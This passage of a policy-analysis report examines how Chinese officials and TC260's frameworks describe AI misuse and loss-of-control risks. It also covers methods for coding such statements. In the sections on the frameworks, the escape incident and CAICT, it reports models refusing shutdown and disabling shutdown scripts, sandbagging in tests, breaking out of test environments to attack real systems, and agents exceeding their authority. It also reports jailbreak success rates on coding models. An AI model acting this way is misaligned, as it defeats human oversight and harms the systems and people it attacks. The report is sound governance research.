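The risk schemes record which risks a text covers, but mostly not how firm its calls for action are. The colours would record this, so a tracker could use them to distinguish an order to inspect every AI system by a deadline from a suggestion to explore inspections.

But the corpus has no categories for AI risks. The codebook's example of yellow, from a text about the 2017 national AI plan, is an instruction to officials to keep a close watch on their tasks and see the blueprint through. That puts real pressure on officials, but only to carry out a development plan. The documents also stop in March 2023, before China's generative AI rules and every version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The corpus has no speeches either, although Sun and colleagues hope to add those of leaders later.

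The scheme counts only instructions to the state. A paragraph that says "providers must shut down a model that escapes its test environment" would be labelled "no directive" because it gives officials no task. If it also told regulators to check, it would count. Chinese AI rules impose many duties on companies, so a tracker would have to add labels for those duties and measure agreement again, because the kappa of 0.86 wouldn't apply to the new labels.

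### Five models and ten policy documents

Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute, gave models a more open-ended task in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*. The models compared a British research agenda on AI safety with nine other policy documents, including President Biden's 2023 executive order and South Korea's AI law. None of the documents was Chinese. The comparison used a fixed taxonomy of 15 activities, such as safety testing, data quality and international cooperation.

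ChatGPT-5.2 first extracted the relevant activities from each document. For each activity, five other models then summarised the relevant content of each pair of documents and scored its similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). All five used the same material, settings and Japanese prompts.

The choice of model changed the results substantially. Scores varied a lot on the authentication of AI-generated content, and the Qwen and Gemma models often disagreed. A tracker that switched models between annual reports could mistake a difference between the models for a shift in Chinese policy. The simplest safeguard is to run the new model on the old texts as well.

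Three AI safety researchers also scored two of the document pairs. On average, each model's scores differed from each researcher's by one to two points, while the researchers' scores differed from one another by about 0.8 points. The researchers were sometimes further apart. On international cooperation, one gave the pairing of the British agenda and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan a 4, another a 5 and the third a 2.

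This comparison probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. The experts saw the extracted activities and a machine-written comparison before scoring, which may have made their scores more alike. The models had no worked examples or detailed scoring guide, and Semitsu and colleagues think this contributed to the gap. But the study didn't test the extraction step. If ChatGPT-5.2 had missed a crucial sentence, neither the experts' scores nor the other models' scores would have revealed it. For a tracker, missing a sentence from Xi Jinping would matter much more than a similarity score one point too high.

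Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, for example by majority vote, and having people review the output. A vote would reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it wouldn't help if all the models made the same mistake.

### Can models recognise AI risks?

The best result for a model on AI risks comes from a study of large companies, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 to decide whether each passage from company documents acknowledged an AI risk. On a sample of 500 passages, agreement (kappa) between the model and individual human coders ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between the humans. The model was therefore at least as consistent with the human coders as they were with one another, although the sample was balanced in part by whether a passage acknowledged a risk, which may have raised both sets of figures.

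It was harder to decide which of 24 risks a passage acknowledged. The team measured overlap, which is the number of labels both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder picks "fraud" and "privacy" and the other picks only "fraud", the overlap is 0.5. Average overlap was 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, and 0.48 to 0.64 between humans. The model also had to quote the words that supported each label, and a person reviewed this evidence before the team made a final decision about a company.

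These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether a model can code Chinese official statements. The process covered only English, so a fluent reader searched the seven Chinese documents by hand. Companies also tend to write about AI risks in more familiar terms than Chinese officials do.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) reports a much lower overlap of 0.33 between a model and a human on ten categories of risk in company annual reports. The gap is partly due to the model giving passages more labels than the human did, many of them valid. No second person coded the same material, so there is no measure of how well two humans would have agreed, and the low figure could reflect a weak model, incomplete human labels or vague categories.

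The MIT AI Risk Initiative's scoring of AGORA documents is the closest existing example of language models coding AI policy documents at scale. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, in which researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six documents came from American jurisdictions, according to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, so the pilot provides no evidence about Chinese texts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says a systematic validation study is still under way.

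"Governance failure" appeared among the risks that documents covered most, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model understood the category too poorly to support this finding. Under the scoring rules, a document should count only if it addresses how governance might fail, so a law that simply creates a new regulator shouldn't qualify. Chinese policy texts contain many new committees, standards and oversight systems, so the same confusion could make Beijing look preoccupied with the failure of its own institutions.

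Language models can therefore do much of the reading, especially when experts have already labelled good examples. They are most useful for finding candidate passages in long standards and plans that few people would read in full. There is much less reason to let a model make the final classification of a speech by Xi, which a person can read in a few minutes.

### A minimum protocol

A codebook should define each category and include difficult examples. The entry for loss of control should include TC260's warning about "loss of control over knowledge" of weapons, which uses the phrase but describes misuse. High agreement between coders doesn't prove that the rules are sensible. If the only rule were "mark yes when 失控 (loss of control) appears", two careful coders would reach a kappa of 1 while both misclassifying that warning. When the rules change, the tracker should publish a new version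 of the codebook and recode the older texts.

**Double coding** means that two people label the texts before seeing each other's answers. They could label all of a collection as small as MIRI's 13 entries in an afternoon. A larger tracker could use a sample, but a random one won't contain enough examples of a rare theme. If 2% of statements mention loss of control, a random sample of 200 will include about four. A better approach is to take one sample from statements that a broad search or a model has flagged and another from the rest, to check what the search or model missed. The tracker should report agreement separately for each sample, because kappa depends on how common the theme is.

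Checking the coding in Chinese requires a fluent reader who hasn't seen the labels assigned from the English. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is a useful model for record-keeping. Its dataset includes the original text beside the English, and two researchers had to validate any record flagged as low-confidence. For languages the team couldn't read well enough, one language model translated the text, another translated it back, and people reviewed any important differences. Translating back wouldn't catch a wrong choice between "AI safety" and "AI security", because both can become 人工智能安全.

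When a tracker publishes disagreements between its coders, it should include the statement, both original labels, the final decision and the reason for it. If nine of the 15 disagreements in the invented example were about whether "controllable" counts as a warning, the tracker's staff would know which rule to fix, and a reader who preferred the other answer could recalculate the total. If the 15 had nothing in common, the coders would probably need more training.

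## What do the records show about misuse and loss of control?

Between 2023 and 2026, explicit warnings about loss of control came first from diplomats and standards drafters, then from the Premier, and then from Xi Jinping. Officials also began to describe AI cyberattacks in much more detail, but few texts outside TC260's Framework discuss AI and weapons at any length. The table lists the main statements and the political rank of each speaker or issuer.

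| Date | Speaker or issuer | Rank | Type of text | Risk named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Science ministry's advisory body | Middle | Ethical norms | AI must remain under human control |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, UN ambassador | Middle | Speech to the Security Council | People must be able to stop AI |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | Middle | Global AI Governance Initiative | Use by terrorists and criminals; human control |
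| November 2023 | China and other governments | High | Bletchley Declaration | Deliberate misuse; problems of control |
| February 2024 | TC260 | Lower | Technical document | Deception, self-replication, biological weapons |
| July 2024 | Central Committee's Third Plenum | Highest | Party resolution | AI safety in general |
| September 2024 | TC260 | Lower | Framework 1.0 | CBRN and cyber misuse; AI seizing control |
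| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, Vice Premier | High | Speech at Davos | Unrestrained competition |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session, led by Xi | Highest | Official summary | AI must be "controllable" |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, Premier | High | World AI Conference speech | AI must remain under human control |
| September 2025 | TC260 | Lower | Framework 2.0 | Terrorists learning to make weapons; AI seizing control |
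| 24 November 2025 | CAICT | Outside the ranking | Think-tank report | Cyber misuse; loss of control as a lesser priority |
| 27 November 2025 | State Council Information Office | High | Arms control white paper | AI and dual-use chemicals |
| March 2026 | National legislature | High | 15th Five-Year Plan | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches |
| June 2026 | Li Qiang | High | Speech in Dalian | Humanity "losing control" |
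| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Highest | World AI Conference speech | Malicious use; loss of control |
| 1 September 2026 | Wang Lihong, CAC | Middle | Press conference | Easier hacking; AI agents attacking real systems |
| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin, state security minister | Middle | Magazine article | Subversion, cyberattacks, spying |
| 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Lower | Framework 3.0 | Cyber misuse; deception, refusal to shut down, self-improvement |
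| 15 September 2026 | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | Middle | Spokesperson's remarks | Misuse; AI "getting out of control" |
| 28 October 2026 | Hu Naying, CAICT | Outside the ranking | Newspaper article | AI agents exceeding their authority |

### The first warnings

The idea that people should stay in control of AI appeared in official texts by 2021, years before Xi spoke of loss of control. But "human control" alone doesn't identify a danger, since it could mean that a doctor should sign off on a diagnosis or that an AI system might resist being switched off. When Zhang Jun said in 2023 that he wanted a stop button, he was closer to the second meaning, but he didn't explain why it might be needed.

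The Global AI Governance Initiative covers both misuse and control in general terms, while the Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern and states that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The declaration is good evidence of what China was willing to sign, but because many governments negotiated the text, it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials would have written themselves.

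The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight in July 2024 carried more authority than TC260's technical document from February, but only the TC260 document named specific frontier risks.

### What changed from Framework 1.0 to 3.0

TC260's three Frameworks are the best documents for measuring change, because the same committee published all of them in the same season for similar readers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described the first as giving "substantial treatment" to frontier risks.

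| Version | CBRN and cyber misuse | AI acting beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Cyberattacks; help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to take control |
| 2.0 (2025) | Terrorists use AI to learn about these weapons and missiles; criminals train "malicious models" | AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes for control; emergency "circuit breakers" |
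| 3.0 (2026) | Attackers give orders in plain language; autonomous cyber weapons spread | Models deceive testers, hide abilities, refuse to shut down and attack real systems; AI improves itself |

The main advance on weapons came in 2025, when TC260 explained that extremist groups might obtain specialist knowledge through AI systems that can retrieve it. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI training takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The remedy changed much less. In 2024, TC260 had advised developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, and in 2025 it repeated this advice and added missiles to the weapons covered.

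Framework 2.0 also covered open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. TC260 warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models. It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer found this countermeasure unsatisfying. It seems unlikely to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

For Framework 3.0, there is less evidence on weapons than on cyberattacks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that the framework includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, but the commentary quotes no wording on weapons. That is too little for a coder to claim that TC260's concern about CBRN rose or fell in 2026.

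The change on cyberattacks is clearer. TC260 now warns that an attacker can carry out a complex attack by describing it in ordinary language, and could build cyber weapons that operate and spread on their own. It also says defences that rely on fixed rules and known attack patterns could fail structurally. A separate entry covers agents that break the rules while working on a legitimate task and attack another system without being told to. Misuse and loss of control therefore both appear under one cybersecurity heading, and a coder who labelled the whole heading "misuse" would lose the warning about agents, which is the most unusual one there.

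TC260's Framework 1.0 described loss of control as a possibility in one sentence, while Framework 3.0 has a box of example incidents taken from industry reports. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or hid what they had done. In one example, models broke out of a test environment and entered real systems to improve their scores.

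TC260 had already mentioned deception in February 2024, but that term could mean almost anything. The newer wording describes a model that scores lower when it detects a test, a behaviour that a laboratory can try to measure.

TC260 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. It writes in the preface to Framework 3.0 that this process has begun to appear, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what they can foresee and control. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. These are strong statements for a Chinese standards committee, but they appear in the preface and the general principles, which don't set out what developers should do.

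The remedies for loss of control have also become more detailed. In 2024 they included emergency controls for key sectors but nothing specific on self-replication. In 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 added circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and put human control at the top of a new list of principles. The 2026 version has an appendix on managing agents. OhmyNews describes a system in which each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. People must approve high-risk actions, and when an agent is retired, its operators cancel its credentials and end any processes still running. This would help against an agent that kept working after its job had ended, though a capable model evading its operators' control might already have copied itself elsewhere.

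Even in Framework 3.0, TC260 uses 失控 (loss of control) for more than AI escaping human direction. The term covers agents whose behaviour goes out of control, but also a single robot that malfunctions and disrupts a group of robots in a warehouse.

### How the warning reached Xi

When Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos in January 2025, he was one of China's seven top leaders and head of the party's science and technology commission. Concordia AI reports that he called unrestrained international competition in AI a "grey rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to a car's brakes, because a driver who can't rely on them can't safely accelerate.

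Ding compared safety to brakes to argue that it allows faster development, and the danger he named was reckless competition between countries. He made no specific claim that AI might escape human direction. A careful coder would therefore record the comparison as a senior leader's argument for safety, even though it is easy to cite as a warning about loss of control.

At the Politburo study session that April, Xi called for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, so that the technology would be "safe, reliable and controllable", a familiar slogan. He repeated the call for these systems in July 2026, this time in public instead of in a closed session, and added that they should prevent malicious use and loss of control.

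Li Qiang's speeches show a similar change. In July 2025 he said that people should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference. In June 2026, at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian, he warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation. That quotation comes from OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), a short AI-written summary, so a tracker should find the Chinese text before treating the wording as Li's. If the summary is accurate, Li named the risk about a month before Xi did.

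The top leadership moved unevenly towards warnings about loss of control. The Five-Year Plan, which came out between Li's two speeches, doesn't include loss of control among the specific AI risks it lists. A few months later, the two most senior officials spoke of loss of control.

An incident in mid-July 2026 then gave Chinese writers a concrete case. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the party journal *Qiushi*, recounts how two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test. The testers had lowered the models' safety restrictions but given them no direct internet access. The models found a way around this barrier, worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to students who climb out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

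Zhong treats loss of control as a real risk but reports that the AI scientist Yann LeCun and others think the fear is exaggerated. Zhong also presents the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety. A Chinese writer can therefore be sincerely worried about loss of control and still use it to criticise the United States.

The break-in probably explains much of the detail in later statements, because Wang Lihong and TC260 both describe models escaping from tests and attacking real systems. It can't explain why leaders began to use the language, since Li spoke in June, before the break-in. Xi spoke within days of the incident, but his speech was probably mostly written by then.

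### Wang Lihong and Chen Yixin

Two officials gave long lists of AI risks in September 2026, and they differ on loss of control. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five on 1 September. The Chinese text in Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) has them in this order:

1. technical weaknesses, such as opaque reasoning and bias
2. sudden leaps in ability, with "extreme loss-of-control risks" (极端失控风险) emerging
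3. AI agents with extensive access, which attackers could hijack
4. misuse, including illegal content and easier access to sensitive biology
5. "technological hegemony", meaning export controls and unfair criticism by other countries

The second item warns of both misuse and loss of control. Wang says that some models have become so good at finding software flaws that they make cyberattacks much easier. He also describes models that escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, and says that extreme loss of control requires a high degree of vigilance. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* includes the incidents but omits the word "extreme" and the call for vigilance, so a coder working from that English version would record a milder warning.

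Concordia AI's archive lists a September issue headlined "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". "AIxBio" often suggests help with making biological weapons, but Wang didn't mention weapons or terrorists. He was concerned that easier access to biology and genetics could lead people to break the rules of research ethics. Framework 2.0 had a very similar entry on research ethics a year earlier, and it also covered the falling demand for traditional labour that Wang mentioned. The new part of his speech was about agents that attack real systems.

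Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September in a magazine run by the CAC. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) both summarise the six risks in it:

1. threats to political security, as hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours
2. more powerful cyberattacks
3. spying and leaks of sensitive data
4. monopolies and technology restrictions that hold other countries back
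5. disruption of society, because laws and ethical rules can't keep up
6. changes in the nature of war

Three of these are mainly about misuse: political manipulation, cyberattacks and spying. AI escaping human control isn't on the list. In the closest passage, Chen says that attack and defence in cyberspace are becoming fully automatic, with AI fighting AI, but is describing countries and organisations that use these tools for their own ends. The Chinese text names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this change.

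The difference between the minister's and the CAC's statements on loss of control is more simply explained by each official describing his own work than by the minister being less worried. The Ministry of State Security looks for foreign spies and subversion, while Wang's bureau deals with the security of computer systems, where a model that breaks out of a test is an obvious problem. To measure a change in the ministry's view, a tracker would need to compare Chen's remarks with earlier statements from the same ministry.

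Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* discusses an earlier essay, from spring 2025 and apparently also by Chen, and suggests that it shows concern about loss of control because it repeats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable". This is weak evidence, because officials have often used that slogan about national security. The 2026 list makes the claim even less plausible.

News reports disagreed about the article's importance. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it Beijing's highest-level and most detailed account of AI safety risks. Xi had addressed the subject in July, so the article can't be the highest-level account. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg report, more cautiously calls it one of the most detailed, and notes that Chen sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and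 rivalry.

Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore quoted by World Journal, believes the article drew a red line before Xi's visit to Washington later that month. The timing fits his reading, but much of the article is domestic guidance that officials needed to read whether or not a summit was coming. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen starts with eight aspects of Xi's instructions on AI that officials must study. According to China Daily, he then recommends a national platform for monitoring AI risks and faster work on legislation.

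### Evidence that these risks are not the priority

Concordia AI found that China's November 2025 arms control white paper calls the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals, which have both peaceful and military uses, "increasingly prominent". The white paper also covers nuclear, biological and cyber issues, but it doesn't mention dangers from AI in those sections, where they would have been relevant.

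Concordia AI's explanation is that the drafters may have wanted to publicise a recent workshop on AI and chemicals, which China co-hosted with the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban. Other Chinese bodies had written about AI's biological and nuclear risks, including TC260 just two months earlier, so the white paper doesn't mean the government is unaware of them. But it shows that a warning in a TC260 framework won't necessarily reach a central government text, even one on the relevant subject.

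The paper is still a small step up in rank. Concordia AI believes it was the first policy document released directly by the central government to highlight the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals. A tracker that recorded only the highest-ranking mention of "CBRN" would show progress in November 2025, while one that recorded each weapon type separately would show progress only on chemicals.

CAICT published its 58-page report three days before the white paper. It ranks risks by how much harm they could do, how likely they are, and how mature the technology behind them is. Severe, likely dangers from current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority, because they are common but do limited harm. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence is a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT considers it unlikely soon, though extremely harmful.

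Whether that ranking is reasonable depends on how much weight severity gets. Suppose a data leak is certain to happen this year and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm from loss of control is then 10 units, ten times that of the data leak. Ranking by expected harm would reverse CAICT's order in this example, but someone with limited staff time might keep it to focus on problems they can already test. CAICT gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority but doesn't dismiss the risk, and it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

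The same report treats cyber misuse as an immediate problem, citing tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to get around their safeguards. CAICT rated nine models medium risk and two high risk. The report has nothing comparable on loss of control, which it discusses partly through a case of AI agents talking in a non-human language.

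CAICT left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks entirely. This surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those risks in public. The omission shows that an institution's most worried speaker may not represent its settled position.

Content control has been a more constant priority than misuse or loss of control. Sheehan and Singer describe the party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering and see it as the main reason for China's binding AI rules. They expected it to remain the top priority even as TC260 paid more attention to weapons and loss of control. CAICT likewise found that Chinese safety tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions more.

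Details of Framework 3.0 reflect this priority. When TC260 describes attackers using hidden instructions to get past a model's safeguards, it mentions illegal information as the result, though the same attack could also produce malware or instructions for a weapon. Chen also lists political security first. The newer warnings about loss of control add to these older concerns rather than replace them.

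High-ranking texts from autumn 2025 also contained little about frontier risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that new AI language in the Cybersecurity Law didn't address specific dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. In November, experts at the CAC's World Internet Conference published a report on CBRN misuse and loss of control, but the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety.

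State media can narrow a document's message after publication. State broadcaster CCTV's summary of Framework 3.0, from 17 September 2026, focuses on grading risks, testing and companies' responsibilities. An official from a CAC data centre says that regulators need better tests for contaminated training data, hidden flaws in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Foreign readers who looked for loss of control, deception and models that refuse to shut down found all three in the framework. The summary mentions none of them, so Chinese viewers who relied on it would hardly know that the framework covers them.

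### A more cautious voice in October

The latest entry in the record comes from CAICT and is useful to compare with the think tank's ranking a year earlier. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (28 October 2026), Hu Naying, a deputy director in CAICT's AI institute, writes that the recent incidents don't prove that AI is generally out of control or conscious. Hu prefers the term 行为越界, roughly "behaviour that oversteps its limits", for systems that go beyond their assigned task or authority.

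CAICT had by then repeated some of the tests itself. Under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu cautions that some of these tests were run without protections that public products have, so the results don't directly measure the danger in everyday use. Looking up published test material is also far less serious than breaking into a working system, even if both count as exceeding authority.

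The article recommends independent testing before the release of highly autonomous models, new tests after major updates, and human approval for actions that involve money, important data or industrial equipment. Hu also argues that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for disconnecting it from the network.

CAICT seems to take autonomous behaviour more seriously than it did in 2025, but the two texts discuss different risks. The earlier report ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence, a future technology. Hu writes about existing agents that break rules during a task, and doesn't re-rank the older risk. A tracker that put both under "loss of control" could report that CAICT had changed its view of one risk, when it may have started to worry about a second.

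### More mentions, higher ranks or clearer wording?

Eight of the 21 entries in the main table date from 2026, including four from the same two weeks in September. The table includes only selected prominent statements, and nobody has counted every official text in each year, so these figures can't establish whether official statements became more frequent. China also holds its annual Cybersecurity Week in September. Wang spoke at a press conference for the event, and TC260 released Framework 3.0 at the opening ceremony. Guo Jiakun was answering questions about warnings from American AI researchers, so his remarks depended partly on what journalists asked.

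Officials also repeat one another. One of Framework 3.0's five principles includes Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, almost word for word, and Zhong's commentary has the same passage. The influence may have run in both directions, since TC260 was using 防范失控 ("prevent loss of control") in 2025, before Xi did. A count of warnings would therefore include the same wording several times. Repeating a leader's words shows that lower bodies have noticed them, but it isn't independent evidence of concern.

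The evidence that warnings now come from higher-ranking officials is much better, at least for loss of control. Comparing similar occasions avoids most of the problems with counting. At the World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang called for human control in 2025 and Xi warned about loss of control in 2026, so both the speaker's rank and the clarity of the warning increased. Li's language also became more explicit between his two speeches. The comparison still rests on a handful of short passages, and such language is absent from at least one major text, the Five-Year Plan.

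Official attention to misuse has not risen as clearly. Officials were already warning about criminals and terrorists in 2023, and Xi's reference to "abuses and malicious use" is less specific than those warnings. A minister has now discussed the cyber threat in detail, but CBRN misuse still appears mostly in TC260's documents, though the white paper has a passage on chemicals.

The best-supported change is that the wording has become more specific, but mostly at the lower ranks. TC260 went from one sentence on AI seizing control to examples of models that disable shutdown scripts, and a CAC official described attacks on real systems. Xi mentioned loss of control in a single clause. The detail comes from officials and experts who rank well below him, so a tracker can't combine it with his mention of the risk and report that China's leaders now give detailed warnings.

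## Do the statements show what the government will do?

Many people read these collections to predict what the government will do. But officials can keep warning about loss of control without being worried about it, and a worried government may not act. An ambassador can easily call for human control of AI, whatever the government believes. A standards committee may be sincere, but Sheehan and Singer describe TC260's Framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, who don't decide what becomes law. A worried leader still has to choose a response, and may prefer more testing to slower development.

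The most direct check is to take old warnings and see what the government did next.

### From a warning to a draft standard

Loss of control is the best example of a warning that seems to have had an effect. TC260 raised it in the non-binding Framework 1.0 in September 2024, and the second version added the principle of preventing loss of control. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website connected this principle to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario, according to the Reuters article *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (CNA, 2026).

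In spring 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises the 11 threats and eight proposed standards in the report. TC260 wants to prioritise six of the standards in the next year or two. Its report is mostly about near-term problems, such as data leaks and agents that use tools without permission. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

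On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates in full. The policy lists "loss of operational control" as a risk to guard against, along with data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. This ministry-level policy came 20 months after the phrase appeared in a voluntary framework.

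Seven weeks later, the Standardization Administration of China issued a plan for a mandatory standard on AI agents in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The plan puts the CAC in charge, gives the work to TC260 and names China Mobile and the national cybersecurity emergency team among the drafters. They have 18 months, until the end of 2027. The same notice covers 28 other standards, for products such as heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The agent standard has the longest schedule of the 29 and is the only one for which the notice also orders an English version.

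This is real movement towards binding rules, but several of the links between the documents are weak. The meaning of "loss of control" changed from one document to the next. Framework 1.0 described AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power. In the May policy, the phrase appears in a list of technical faults. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) lists 行为失控 ("behavioural loss of control") beside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. An office agent that deleted the wrong folder could fit that description. A keyword search would therefore show a single risk moving up through the policy system, even though a person labelling events might identify two different risks.

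News reports also make the May policy sound more binding than it is. According to CNA, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In Geopolitechs' translation, that wording is in a section on developing the industry's technical tools and reads more like a research task than a legal duty. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls the document "high-level opinions". The most binding part covers sensitive sectors, where regulators are to decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls.

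It is also unclear whether Framework 1.0 caused any of this, because the three bodies might have written much the same list without it. The CAC official who explained the policy's background said the policy carried out the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. The official also cited Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, but not TC260's Framework. Another likely cause is the agent program OpenClaw, which set off a series of security warnings in early 2026.

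It is not yet clear whether the 2024 warning shaped the standard, because the notice gives only the standard's title. TC260 has previously left frontier risks out of a standard after including them in a non-binding document, as it did with biological weapons in 2024. If the final text includes instructions for stopping an agent that resists shutdown, that will be good evidence that the warning influenced it. If it covers only passwords, permissions and record-keeping, the evidence will be much weaker.

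### What a proper test would count

One case of a warning followed by a rule can't establish a pattern, especially when the researcher starts from the rule and looks back for a warning. TC260's Frameworks list so many risks that almost any later rule will address one of them.

Suppose a researcher lists 50 AI risks and records which ones TC260 warned about and which led to a binding rule within three years.

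| | Rule | No rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 warned | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| TC260 did not warn | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

TC260's warnings are useful for predicting rules, even though most did not lead to one. Of the 20 warnings, 8 (40%) led to a rule, while only 10% of the other risks got one. Of the 11 rules, 8 (73%) had an earlier warning, but that figure does not measure how often a warning leads to a rule.

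Nobody appears to have run this test on Chinese statements about AI. A researcher who did would have to fix the list of warnings and decide what counts as a match before looking at the outcomes. The match should depend on the danger described, since a shared word such as 失控 ("loss of control") proves little. The researcher should also mark warnings that are too recent to judge as pending, so that Framework 3.0's warnings from September 2026 are not unfairly counted as failures before the end of the year.

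Trackers should also report results separately for each kind of speaker. TC260 writes standards under the CAC's guidance, so its warnings are partly early drafts of its own later work. They ought to predict rules better than an ambassador's speech.

Some failures that such a test would count are already visible. TC260 warned about biological weapons in February 2024, but the May 2026 policy's passage on criminal uses lists automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and fraud, without mentioning weapons. Xi called for emergency response systems for AI in April 2025. China had guidelines on AI emergencies by that autumn, but Concordia AI found that they mentioned frontier risks only briefly. It also found that the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law added no legal requirements.

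The CAC can move much faster than this. It published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finalised them in April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for children under 14 to use companion services. The final version was softer on companies than the draft in several other respects, but it is binding. Slow procedures alone are therefore unlikely to explain the slow progress on loss of control. Officials may consider the danger less urgent, or may not yet know what to require, since it is easier to ban a type of product than to specify how a developer should prove that an agent will obey.

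### Soft documents and foreign audiences

Sceptics point out that catastrophic risks have entered Chinese policy mainly through non-binding texts. In 2025 Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not hurried to pass new binding laws after its generative AI rules, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly Frameworks. Geopolitechs interprets the May 2026 policy to mean that China will "deploy first, govern along the way".

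According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts consider American fears about agents overstated. They argue that the frightening scenarios assume an agent has unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap its computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. This is a reasonable answer to the risk of an agent running up a large bill, but it is less convincing for a model that finds a way around its limits, as OpenAI's models did two months after the policy came out. Chinese experts may have changed their minds since then, so their earlier confidence shouldn't be treated as a settled official view.

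A non-binding document can still affect what companies do. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted by China Daily, said that regulators may use Framework 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that expects an inspection would then have a reason to follow it. To check whether this happens, a researcher could look for the Framework's measures in inspection reports and companies' safety documents.

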